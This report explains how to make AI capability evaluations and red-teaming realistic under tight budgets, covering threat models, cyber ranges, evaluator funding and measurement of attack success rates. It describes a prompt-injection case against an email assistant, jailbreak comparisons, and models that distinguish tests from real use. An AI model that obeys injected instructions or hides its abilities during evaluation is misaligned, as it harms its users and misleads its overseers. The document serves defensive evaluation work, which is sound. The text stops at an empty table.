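# Keeping AI capability tests and red-teaming realistic on a limited budget

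## What makes a test of an AI system adversarially realistic

AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms test advanced AI systems for the harm hostile users could do with them. Some tests measure whether an AI model can carry out an attack itself, such as breaking into a computer network. Others measure whether a person can get around a developer's protections on a model. Every test needs a person or program to play the attacker, and the result means little without knowing who or what that attacker was and what defences it faced.

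In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained computer security puzzle, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The puzzle's designer planted the weakness, so a solution exists. There may be no way into a network whose builders tried to secure it and planted no weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated network of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

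The same two models had scored almost equally on narrower tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security-testing firm Irregular reports that in its own trials Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94% on a set of well-scoped network-attack tasks. Anyone who had seen only the 94% would have expected Sol to make some progress in attacking a company network. Irregular and AISI used different set-ups, so this comparison is rough, but Irregular's own results for Astra show a similar gap. Astra solved only 86 of 226 challenges when the targets were real, current software and hardware with no planted flaw.

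AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which covers an Anthropic model, points out that even expert-level puzzles test skills one at a time, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

### The components of adversarial realism

Adversarial realism is how closely a test's attacker matches the attackers of concern in goals, skill, resources, access and persistence, and how closely its defences match the ones they would face. The same test can be realistic for a lone amateur and far too mild for an intelligence service, so evaluators need a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they can reach, and how much time, money and knowledge they have.

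A test ends when the model reaches its goal, so a narrow goal can leave out later steps of a real attack. In AISI's hardened network, the models had to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists that narrow goal among the test's limits. A thief would still have to find the valuable files and get them out. Goals can also be too vague. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Given such broad aims, some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

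*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators assessing misuse risk must be more skilled than potential attackers at finding and exploiting ways in. But Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so an ingenious research attack may be a poor guide to what criminals will try.

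Resources are the time, computing, money and expert help available to the attacker. Feffer and colleagues want testers to say whether their own resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary".

Access means where the attacker starts and what it can reach. In AISI's test, a misconfigured router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, as Help Net Security explains, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026), quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise". This is reasonable to test, since some attackers do begin with a foothold, but AISI had planned a different test. The next version will test outside and inside starts separately.

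Persistence is how long attackers keep going and how often they come back. On an easier simulated network, AISI saw Claude Mythos Preview finish the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance could be lower on a real network, where a clumsy first attempt may alert the people who run it and make the second attempt harder.

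Opposition includes both the technical defences and the people who run them. AISI's easier networks had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. The hardened network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. The testers had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly inside the simulation. The network had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that real organisations accumulate. The lack of old equipment may have made the attack harder, since such equipment usually gives an intruder more to exploit.

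### The model as attacker and the model as target

People use "red-teaming" loosely for two kinds of test that need to be kept separate. A capability evaluation uses the model as the attacker to find out what it can do when it tries. In a safeguard test, the model is the target, and testers check whether attackers can get a protected system to do what its developer forbids.

The developer's safeguards get in the way of a capability evaluation, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power. AISI has pointed out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much it would rise with further engineering, and that a software bug in the test can make a model look weaker than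 it is.

Much of that engineering goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. Evaluators also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) the model may read and write in one attempt. The scaffold and budget largely determine how skilled and persistent the simulated attacker is. They are realistic when they match what a determined outsider could build and pay for.

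Evaluators often give the model a cyber range to attack, which is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. Experts built AISI's ranges, and in the earlier ones they arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain for the model to follow. The realism of such a test depends mostly on the target's defences, how messy the network is, and whether anyone is watching for attacks.

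In a safeguard test, the attacker is instead a person, or a program that a person directs, whose relevant skill is persuading a model or getting past its filters. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. Testers need all of these measures switched on and set up as they are for customers. In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for experts in the relevant subject, training for red teams in the common ways around safeguards, and realistic deployment settings.

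A test that sends a set of separate prompts, each only once, would not measure the effect of an attacker's retries or of a developer's monitoring across conversations. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. An attacker who can rephrase and retry will look for requests in the other 8.5%. But OpenAI also monitors activity across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky, and someone who keeps retrying is likely to run into those measures.

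For this reason, it is often more useful for a safeguard test to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that has a red team make this estimate, then feeds it into a quantitative model of how much the AI assistant would help people do harm.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past Astra's safeguards and then a company's defences, and AISI measured only the second step. Someone who stole the model, or had an equally capable one with downloadable weights, could skip the first step.

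### Where the term comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Feffer and colleagues date the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red team units, and security testers increasingly tried to deceive staff and gain physical entry as well as making technical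 attacks.

AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" late and broadened its meaning. Few people in the field knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to Majumdar and colleagues, yet within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentions red-teaming eight times and defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. RAND's red team imitated a particular enemy, but the order's definition includes "adversarial methods" without specifying an adversary, so almost any search for faults could qualify. Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues also complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the products, people and institutions around it.

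### False reassurance and false alarm

An unrealistic test can mislead in either direction. If the simulated attacker is weaker than the real one, the test gives false reassurance. Even a spending cap can cause this. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) argues that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much computing the testers allowed. The Decoder reports that when AISI raised the caps on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25 percent. Evaluation awareness is a cause that is harder to fix. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, observe that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Safeguard tests can also give false reassurance. Crowds of volunteers with little time try the easy attacks, and Feffer and colleagues found that harms that take more work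 to provoke may go untested.

A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that protections have to allow for more capability than the model has shown, and that nobody can be certain how much more.

Testers can also make the opposite error, a false alarm, if they give the attacker advantages that a real one would lack or leave out defences that a real one would meet. Irregular found that Astra could exploit a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs a web page's code, but the testers had disabled the sandbox that confines such code. Irregular says plainly that under ordinary settings the attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Readers who missed that sentence would think the model had broken the whole browser. False alarms can delay useful products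 and send defenders after the wrong problem, and they make the next warning easier to ignore.

A test can overstate the threat from an AI system in some ways and understate it in others. AISI's hardened network gave the models a better start than intended and no human opponents, which makes the attack look more effective than it was. But AISI also acknowledged that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum ability. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Both views can be right, because the test probably understates what the models can do and overstates how easily the same attack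 would succeed against a network with a competent security team. The two errors can't be offset against each other.

A test biased in a known direction can still be worth running when evaluators cannot afford full realism. If a model fails even with every advantage, testers have good reason to be reassured, and if it succeeds despite being held back, they have real cause for alarm. Success with too much help and failure with too little are uninformative, and testers can recognise these results only by keeping track of how much help the attacker had.

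### What is in short supply

Evaluators' budgets differ widely, but the same few resources run short. The first is experts who can attack a network well or judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a weapon, since they usually have other work they could be doing. Time is also short because a test that ends after a model's release comes too late to affect the release. Computing power limits how many attempts testers can run and how long each can last.

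Access to models is also scarce, and money alone does not buy it. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds of testers reached the models only through the standard developer interface, while experts sometimes got versions without the safety guardrails. Testers who wanted to train one model to attack another usually needed its full parameters.

Even hard tests can reach saturation, the point at which leading models score so near the top that the test no longer tells them apart. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. AISI's hardened network took months to build, and the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but Astra got in on its first try.

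## The budgets, staff and time that evaluators have

An evaluator's budget can be cut in absolute terms, or it can be cut in relative terms if it stays level while tests become more expensive and developers release models more often. Neither of the main government evaluators in the US and the UK has recently had an absolute cut. The regular budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has stayed level, and the budget of the UK's AISI is rising.

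The workload has grown for both. OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of 2026, and AISI has built a series of harder ranges since April. According to AISI's August job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the cyber team will have to move faster and deliver more complex evaluations over the next year. A flat budget therefore probably buys less testing than it did, although this is an inference from the workload, not a measured price increase.

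### CAISI's level budget and its move towards the White House

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the events below happened while it was still called CAISI.

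CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is drawing over two years from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. By that count, CAISI's funding rose 50%, but a two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

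A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer also gives a procedural reason, which is that House rules stop a bill from allocating more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the larger sum.

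CAISI also had three heads in about four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. According to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Fall's departure may have been less abrupt than it looked, because a Commerce official said the appointment had been interim from the outset (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

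In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that testing continued internally. Until then CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, though NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that it had revealed little about its methods. Without the reports, outsiders are even less able to judge whether its simulated attackers are realistic.

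In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

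A White House official gave coordination as the reason, saying that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made. In June a spokeswoman had described AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute. The administration has not argued in public that CAISI should stay small, and Kratsios told Obernolte's hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Transformer doubts that more money would be enough, because no law requires federal agencies or AI companies to listen to CAISI.

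### AISI's growing budget and its limit on pay

AISI reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer describes this as almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The funding ratios differ mostly because of the loan. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, which is just under six times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and nearly nine times its $10 million without it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a much larger figure of £360 million in government money backing AISI. That can't be a yearly budget, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's $10 million a year.

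Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (Barker, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the government assigned AISI £240 million as part of a £2 billion AI plan that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share is spread evenly over those four years, it comes to £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI reports. That would have been a relative cut and possibly a small absolute one. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, but over the same four years it would raise the average to about £90 million a year.

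AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in mid-2026, and by December Engadget was quoting Henry de Zoete as chief executive. Unlike CAISI, AISI continued to publish, but it keeps much of its research private. It has no power to regulate and does not learn how companies train their models.

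AISI's main difficulty is hiring. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI has already raised pay well above civil service base salaries. At the top of the scale, a £70,395 allowance for technical skill nearly doubles the £74,605 base.

The limit on each salary, more than the total budget, seems to keep AISI from matching private offers. If AISI paid 100 people at the top rate, their salaries and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of its £66 million budget, although it employs more than 100 people. A bigger budget could pay for more people who are willing to work at government rates, but it would not remove the limit on each salary.

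Other conditions further limit who can take these jobs. The cyber post that AISI advertised in August requires security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years. Senior people may have to give up investments. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and Anthropic's value has since risen more than a hundredfold.

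Kratsios described the same problem in the US, where testing experts could easily earn more at a company. US officials and AISI staff both talk of "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before returning to industry. Anyone recruited that way is likely to come from an AI developer, and Burns's removal may make them hesitate to apply to CAISI.

### What a test costs

The main costs of a test are building it, running it, measuring how well people do at the same task (a human baseline), having experts review the results, and keeping dangerous material secure. Their proportions vary widely, and running the model can be the cheapest part.

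AISI's hardest range, an extreme case, took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. The median run on it cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even a single employee on AISI's lowest salary would have cost about £32,000 ($42,000) in pay and pension over those five months, enough for about 250 median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The real team must have cost far more.

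Running costs are not always so small. Developers and well-funded institutes already have computing power, but a small outside group may have to rent it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, warned in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that costs can rise tenfold or more when a model is too large to run on one computer and needs several.

Human baselines can cost more than the model's own attempts. The New York Times reports that an earlier AISI range, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a skilled person about 20 hours. At $100 an hour, one person's attempt would cost $2,000, and a baseline from ten people $20,000. Asking an expert to estimate how long the task would take costs less, but the comparison between model and human then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

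For expert review, the most detailed public estimate is older and concerns a milder kind of harm. Ofcom imagined a large social media service, used mostly by children, testing a new chatbot for content that encourages eating disorders. A team of 12 writes prompts by hand, uses a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, and sorts the answers with automatic classifiers. Ofcom estimated the work in person-days:

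| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

Even with automated attacks, more than 60% of the labour comes before or after the attacks. The specialist in eating disorders works 33 of the 143 days, all of them on planning, analysis and reporting. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, the exercise would cost about $114,000. Ofcom left out the cost of fixing any problems the team found and the cost of computing, which it expected to be minor for most services. It also expected later exercises to be cheaper than the first.

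Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm had disclosed the full cost of its red-teaming, though some had disclosed numbers of people, hours or pay. Fifty experts tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly for about $100 an hour, so their fees came to between $50,000 and $200,000. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attack prompts. Meta had 350 people red-team Llama 2, about 20 of them employees.

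Security costs are the hardest to estimate. AISI has to put staff through vetting, and anyone testing a model with its safeguards disabled has to control who has access to it. Some tests also carry legal risks. Ofcom points out that testers in the UK could commit an offence by getting a model to produce sexual images of children, so they may need legal advice and have to test for such material indirectly.

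### How much time testers get

The length of a testing period is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Outside experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI over six months, but some spent only 10 hours on it and others 40, the equivalent of one working week. Ofcom learned that Google's red-team exercises typically lasted between six weeks and three months, but not how many people took part.

AISI can work quickly. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had longer to test, since a developer can give access before the announcement. Its red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. A successful attack can end a test early, but if the team had found nothing after six hours, it would have learned only that the safeguards could withstand six hours of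 its work.

Long tasks also limit how often testers can correct their mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the hardest range took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. Testers can run several copies at once, but if they later find a fault in the set-up, repeating the test takes nearly two more days. A team with a week before release could run three or four rounds back to back, or fewer if it allowed time to read the results. That may be one reason to publish a result with a known fault, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's range, and correct the fault in the next version.

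### Which parts of realism go first

AISI's hardest range lacked human defenders, real users, old equipment and the cloud services that most organisations use to manage logins. AISI documents these omissions but has not said that its budget caused them, so any link to cost is an inference.

The inference is strongest for human defenders, because testers would have to pay them again for every run. Paying one defender $100 an hour to watch GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would cost $1,540, about nine times as much as the run itself. A real security team has several people working in shifts. Builders have to set up secure settings on the simulated machines only once and can then reuse them for every model. An evaluator short of money would therefore probably keep the hardened machines and drop the human defenders.

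Long red-teaming attempts are expensive for a similar reason. A red-teaming expert told Ofcom that attackers may spend hours trying to get around a model's safeguards, often in long conversations, and that evaluators may not be able to do the same. Another interviewee said that reviewers often reach their limit after 20 hours of reading a model's output. One expert thought firms were less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, so developers may have little incentive to pay for longer attempts. Ordinary users rarely continue for that many exchanges, but a determined attacker might.

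Human baselines are probably also at risk of being cut when budgets are tight, because a test still produces a score without them. Clutter such as forgotten accounts and outdated machines is probably at risk too, because it takes time to build and makes failures harder to explain.

Some gaps in realism have technical causes. The Windows security feature that AISI switched off worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. A larger budget might have paid for physical computers, but it would not have made the feature work in AISI's simulation.

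## Turning a threat model into a test

No evaluator can afford to imitate every possible attacker. Writing a threat model makes the evaluator choose which ones to leave out before paying for testers or software. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. A bank that fears burglars gives the testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault gives them personnel files. Lockpicks could ruin the con artist test, because an employee who saw them would become suspicious. If the bank chooses the wrong equipment and the vault stays shut, it will feel safer than it should.

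### From a named attacker to a specification

European banks already have a detailed procedure for choosing which attackers to simulate. In the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU scheme, specialists attack a bank's live systems with its permission. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) begins with the functions that matter most, such as taking deposits, and with "flags", the targets that testers will try to reach. An intelligence firm then ranks specific groups by their intent and ability to attack those functions, gives evidence of their motives, and explains why it excluded other groups. After that, the firm works out each group's methods and writes scenarios, generally at least six, and the bank chooses at least three of them.

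The same order works for an AI system. One of CSET's examples is an office assistant that can read and send a company's email. An attacker sends the assistant a message containing hidden instructions, hoping it will reply with private data.

The evaluator first names an actor specific enough to suggest a goal. "Hackers" is too broad, but "a thief who sells unpublished financial results" would want to obtain those results before the company announces them. The evaluator then decides what access the actor has. This thief can send the company email but can't log in to anything. Some evaluators limit access very tightly. The automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, may alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. CSET gives its attackers "some knowledge of the AI system", which an evaluator would have to make more precise, perhaps by letting testers read the product's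 public manual but not its internal instructions.

CSET's example has no limits on time or money, so the evaluator has to add them, such as one week of work and 50 emails. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the field agree on standard specifications, which would set the red team's expertise, size, working time and starting access for several grades of attacker, from persistent groups outside government to the best-funded states. To imitate those states, testers might start with an insider's password and full knowledge of the system.

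The success criterion can be harder to write for an AI system than for a computer network. Network testers usually succeed by taking control of something, such as a machine or an account. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that existing frameworks have no clear criterion for an attack that changes an AI system's behaviour without breaking into any computer. The attack on the email assistant is an example, because the assistant would send the data using permissions the company gave it. A workable criterion would be that the assistant sends any part of a marked document to an outside address.

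The last thing to write is the claim that the result should support. In a post about a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET says red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there isn't one. The claim therefore has to include the attacker's limits, as in "a thief with no login and one week of work failed to obtain marked documents". Writing the claim before the test can also save money. If the company needs reassurance about foreign intelligence services, it can see before paying for the test that a week of work by testers with no special access won't provide it.

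CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and concluded that each has a threat model built into its design, so a team with little money that starts with whatever free software it can find may end up adopting the tool's threat model instead of defining its own. Nvidia's Garak mainly tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions a model was given. It is convenient, but it sends a fixed set of prompts and may miss attacks that adapt over a long conversation. AISI's Inspect lets testers define their own attacker, but they have to supply the data and write code.

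### The threat model in mathematical form

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) expresses a threat model as a triple, (*s*, *D*, *C*). Its example is jailbreaking, so each of the attacker's goals is a harmful request that the model should refuse.

The success criterion *s* is a function that takes a request and the model's response, and returns 1 if the response is the kind of behaviour the testers are looking for and 0 otherwise. It represents a perfect judge, such as an expert who applies the company's policy without error. *D* is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each. *C* covers the remaining conditions, including the attacker's access, information, resources and methods. If a program plays the attacker, *C* also includes the wording of its instructions.

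Together these define a quantity, α (alpha), which is the probability that an attacker working under conditions *C* achieves a goal drawn at random from *D*, as judged by *s*:

α = Pr(*s* = 1), for goals drawn from *D* under conditions *C*

Nobody can observe α directly. Testers try a limited number of goals and use a fallible judge, either a person or a program, in place of *s*. They then report the attack success rate (ASR):

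ASR = goals judged to have been achieved ÷ goals attempted

The ASR estimates α, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates a party's support. If a team reports an ASR of 20% without stating its triple, readers can't tell what the 20% estimates.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows how much a test's result depends on *s*. A simulated caller tried to defraud four AI bank agents, each with 17 tools for looking up and changing accounts and a library of 698 policy documents. In a preliminary run of 107 attacks, the agents handled between 49% and 65% safely. Pai and Xian judged the whole conversation, so an agent could refuse a fraudulent transfer and still fail. It typically also had to recognise the sign of fraud, give the right reason if it passed the case to a human, and log important actions. If *s* had been "the caller obtained money or data", the attack success rate might have been much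 lower for the same conversations.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Companies compare attack success rates to argue that a new model is safer than an old one, and researchers compare them to argue that their attack works better than a rival's. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for such comparisons. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the two rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each reported rate measures its quantity accurately.

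Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which coherence fails. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for its rival. Their method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The rival method got a single response per request. Extra attempts raise the success rate even if the method is no better, so the two rates measure different things. A larger sample of requests would not have fixed this. Huang's method may still be better, but we can't tell from these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 attempts as well.

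Validity can fail even when both tests use the same judge. Suppose the judge correctly recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes. The expected rate is then:

expected ASR = *t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, both with α = 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. The paper's figures imply that *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. Anyone comparing the published rates would think the second system was clearly less safe.

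Testers can correct for this if they know *t* and *f*, by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

For the first system this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50, and for the second (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. An expert can estimate *t* and *f* by checking a sample of the judge's decisions on each system. This takes less time than reading every response, but a small sample makes the correction uncertain. CSET's survey suggests that testers will have to organise this themselves. More than half of the tools that could run tests used AI judges, but CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in the documentation and no tool that explicitly supported human scoring.

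Validity also depends on the requests that testers use to represent *D*. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests, all supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, and no reasonable reading of those policies forbids answering it. They judged that, of ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on requests like these is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

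These requirements apply only to red-teaming meant to measure something. A single example of a serious failure can be valuable even without an estimate of how often it occurs, and looking for one may be a better use of a very small budget.

### Known attackers and imagined ones

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams have neglected threat modelling and should learn from cybersecurity. They say these teams often test the model alone, overlook easier routes to the same result, and speculate about threats without intelligence about real attackers. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a target or analysing its vulnerabilities, which are routine steps in a cyber exercise. None of the cyber papers described an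 attack on an AI component. But published papers may be a poor guide to what company red teams do, because companies keep much of their testing private.

The complaint about easier routes is the most useful for a team with little money. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism of jailbreak studies that worked hard to extract information anyone could find with a web search. The thief who wants unpublished results might likewise skip the AI assistant and send an employee a fake login page. A test of the assistant alone would miss that route, and the company could spend its whole budget strengthening the part the thief was least likely to attack. CSET accepts that testers focus on single models because their time is limited, but it recommends testing whole systems where possible. It also suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards to see how much difference they make.

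Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to write a specific threat model and keep to it. They also recommend building profiles of attackers from intelligence reports and records of how people use the system, and focusing on the vulnerabilities with the highest combination of harm and likelihood. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that borrowed procedures would hold back a fast-changing field. They answer that attackers take the easiest path, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the software. This argument is convincing for products such as the email assistant, but less so for a danger such as help with making a biological weapon, where there may be no network to attack and few past cases to learn from.

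Evaluators also have good reason to test against attacks that nobody has seen yet. Records of past attacks reflect what was worthwhile with the tools attackers had at the time. If a new model makes a previously impractical attack practical, the lack of past cases is weak evidence that the attack won't happen. Some harms are so large that waiting for the first case would be reckless. Hard tests can also take months to build, so an evaluator who waits for an incident before starting will be late.

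The drawback of speculative threat models is that people can imagine any number of them and have little evidence for ranking them. Time spent on imagined attacks also leaves less time for attacks known to occur. Sinha and colleagues don't rule out speculative threat models, especially in research, but they want the models to be grounded in reality and want testers to imitate them accurately.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, requires at least three scenarios. No more than one may be based on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". The ECB calls this "scenario X", and it also expects the other scenarios to anticipate what known attackers will do next. Reserving a minority of the effort for imagined attacks seems a sensible starting point for AI tests too, although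 a model with very new abilities might justify a larger share.

Few AI evaluators could copy the rest of the EU procedure. It requires at least three people and an active attack lasting at least 12 weeks, which is 180 person-days if all three work full time. Gathering intelligence takes about four more weeks.

### Finding the phases where AI would help most

An evaluator who can't afford to test a whole attack can test the part where AI would make the most difference. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to find that part in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They reasoned that advanced attacks have been rare partly because some phases take a long time, cost a lot or need unusual skill, so AI would increase the danger most by making those phases faster, cheaper or easier.

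They first assembled a set of typical attacks from incident records and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven types, including phishing and malware, based on how common each was, how much damage it did and how much AI was likely to help. They then looked for bottlenecks, the phases that cost attackers the most. The next steps are to design tests for those phases and combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper a given model would make each attack.

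To check the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google studied 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 to 2023, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

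| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
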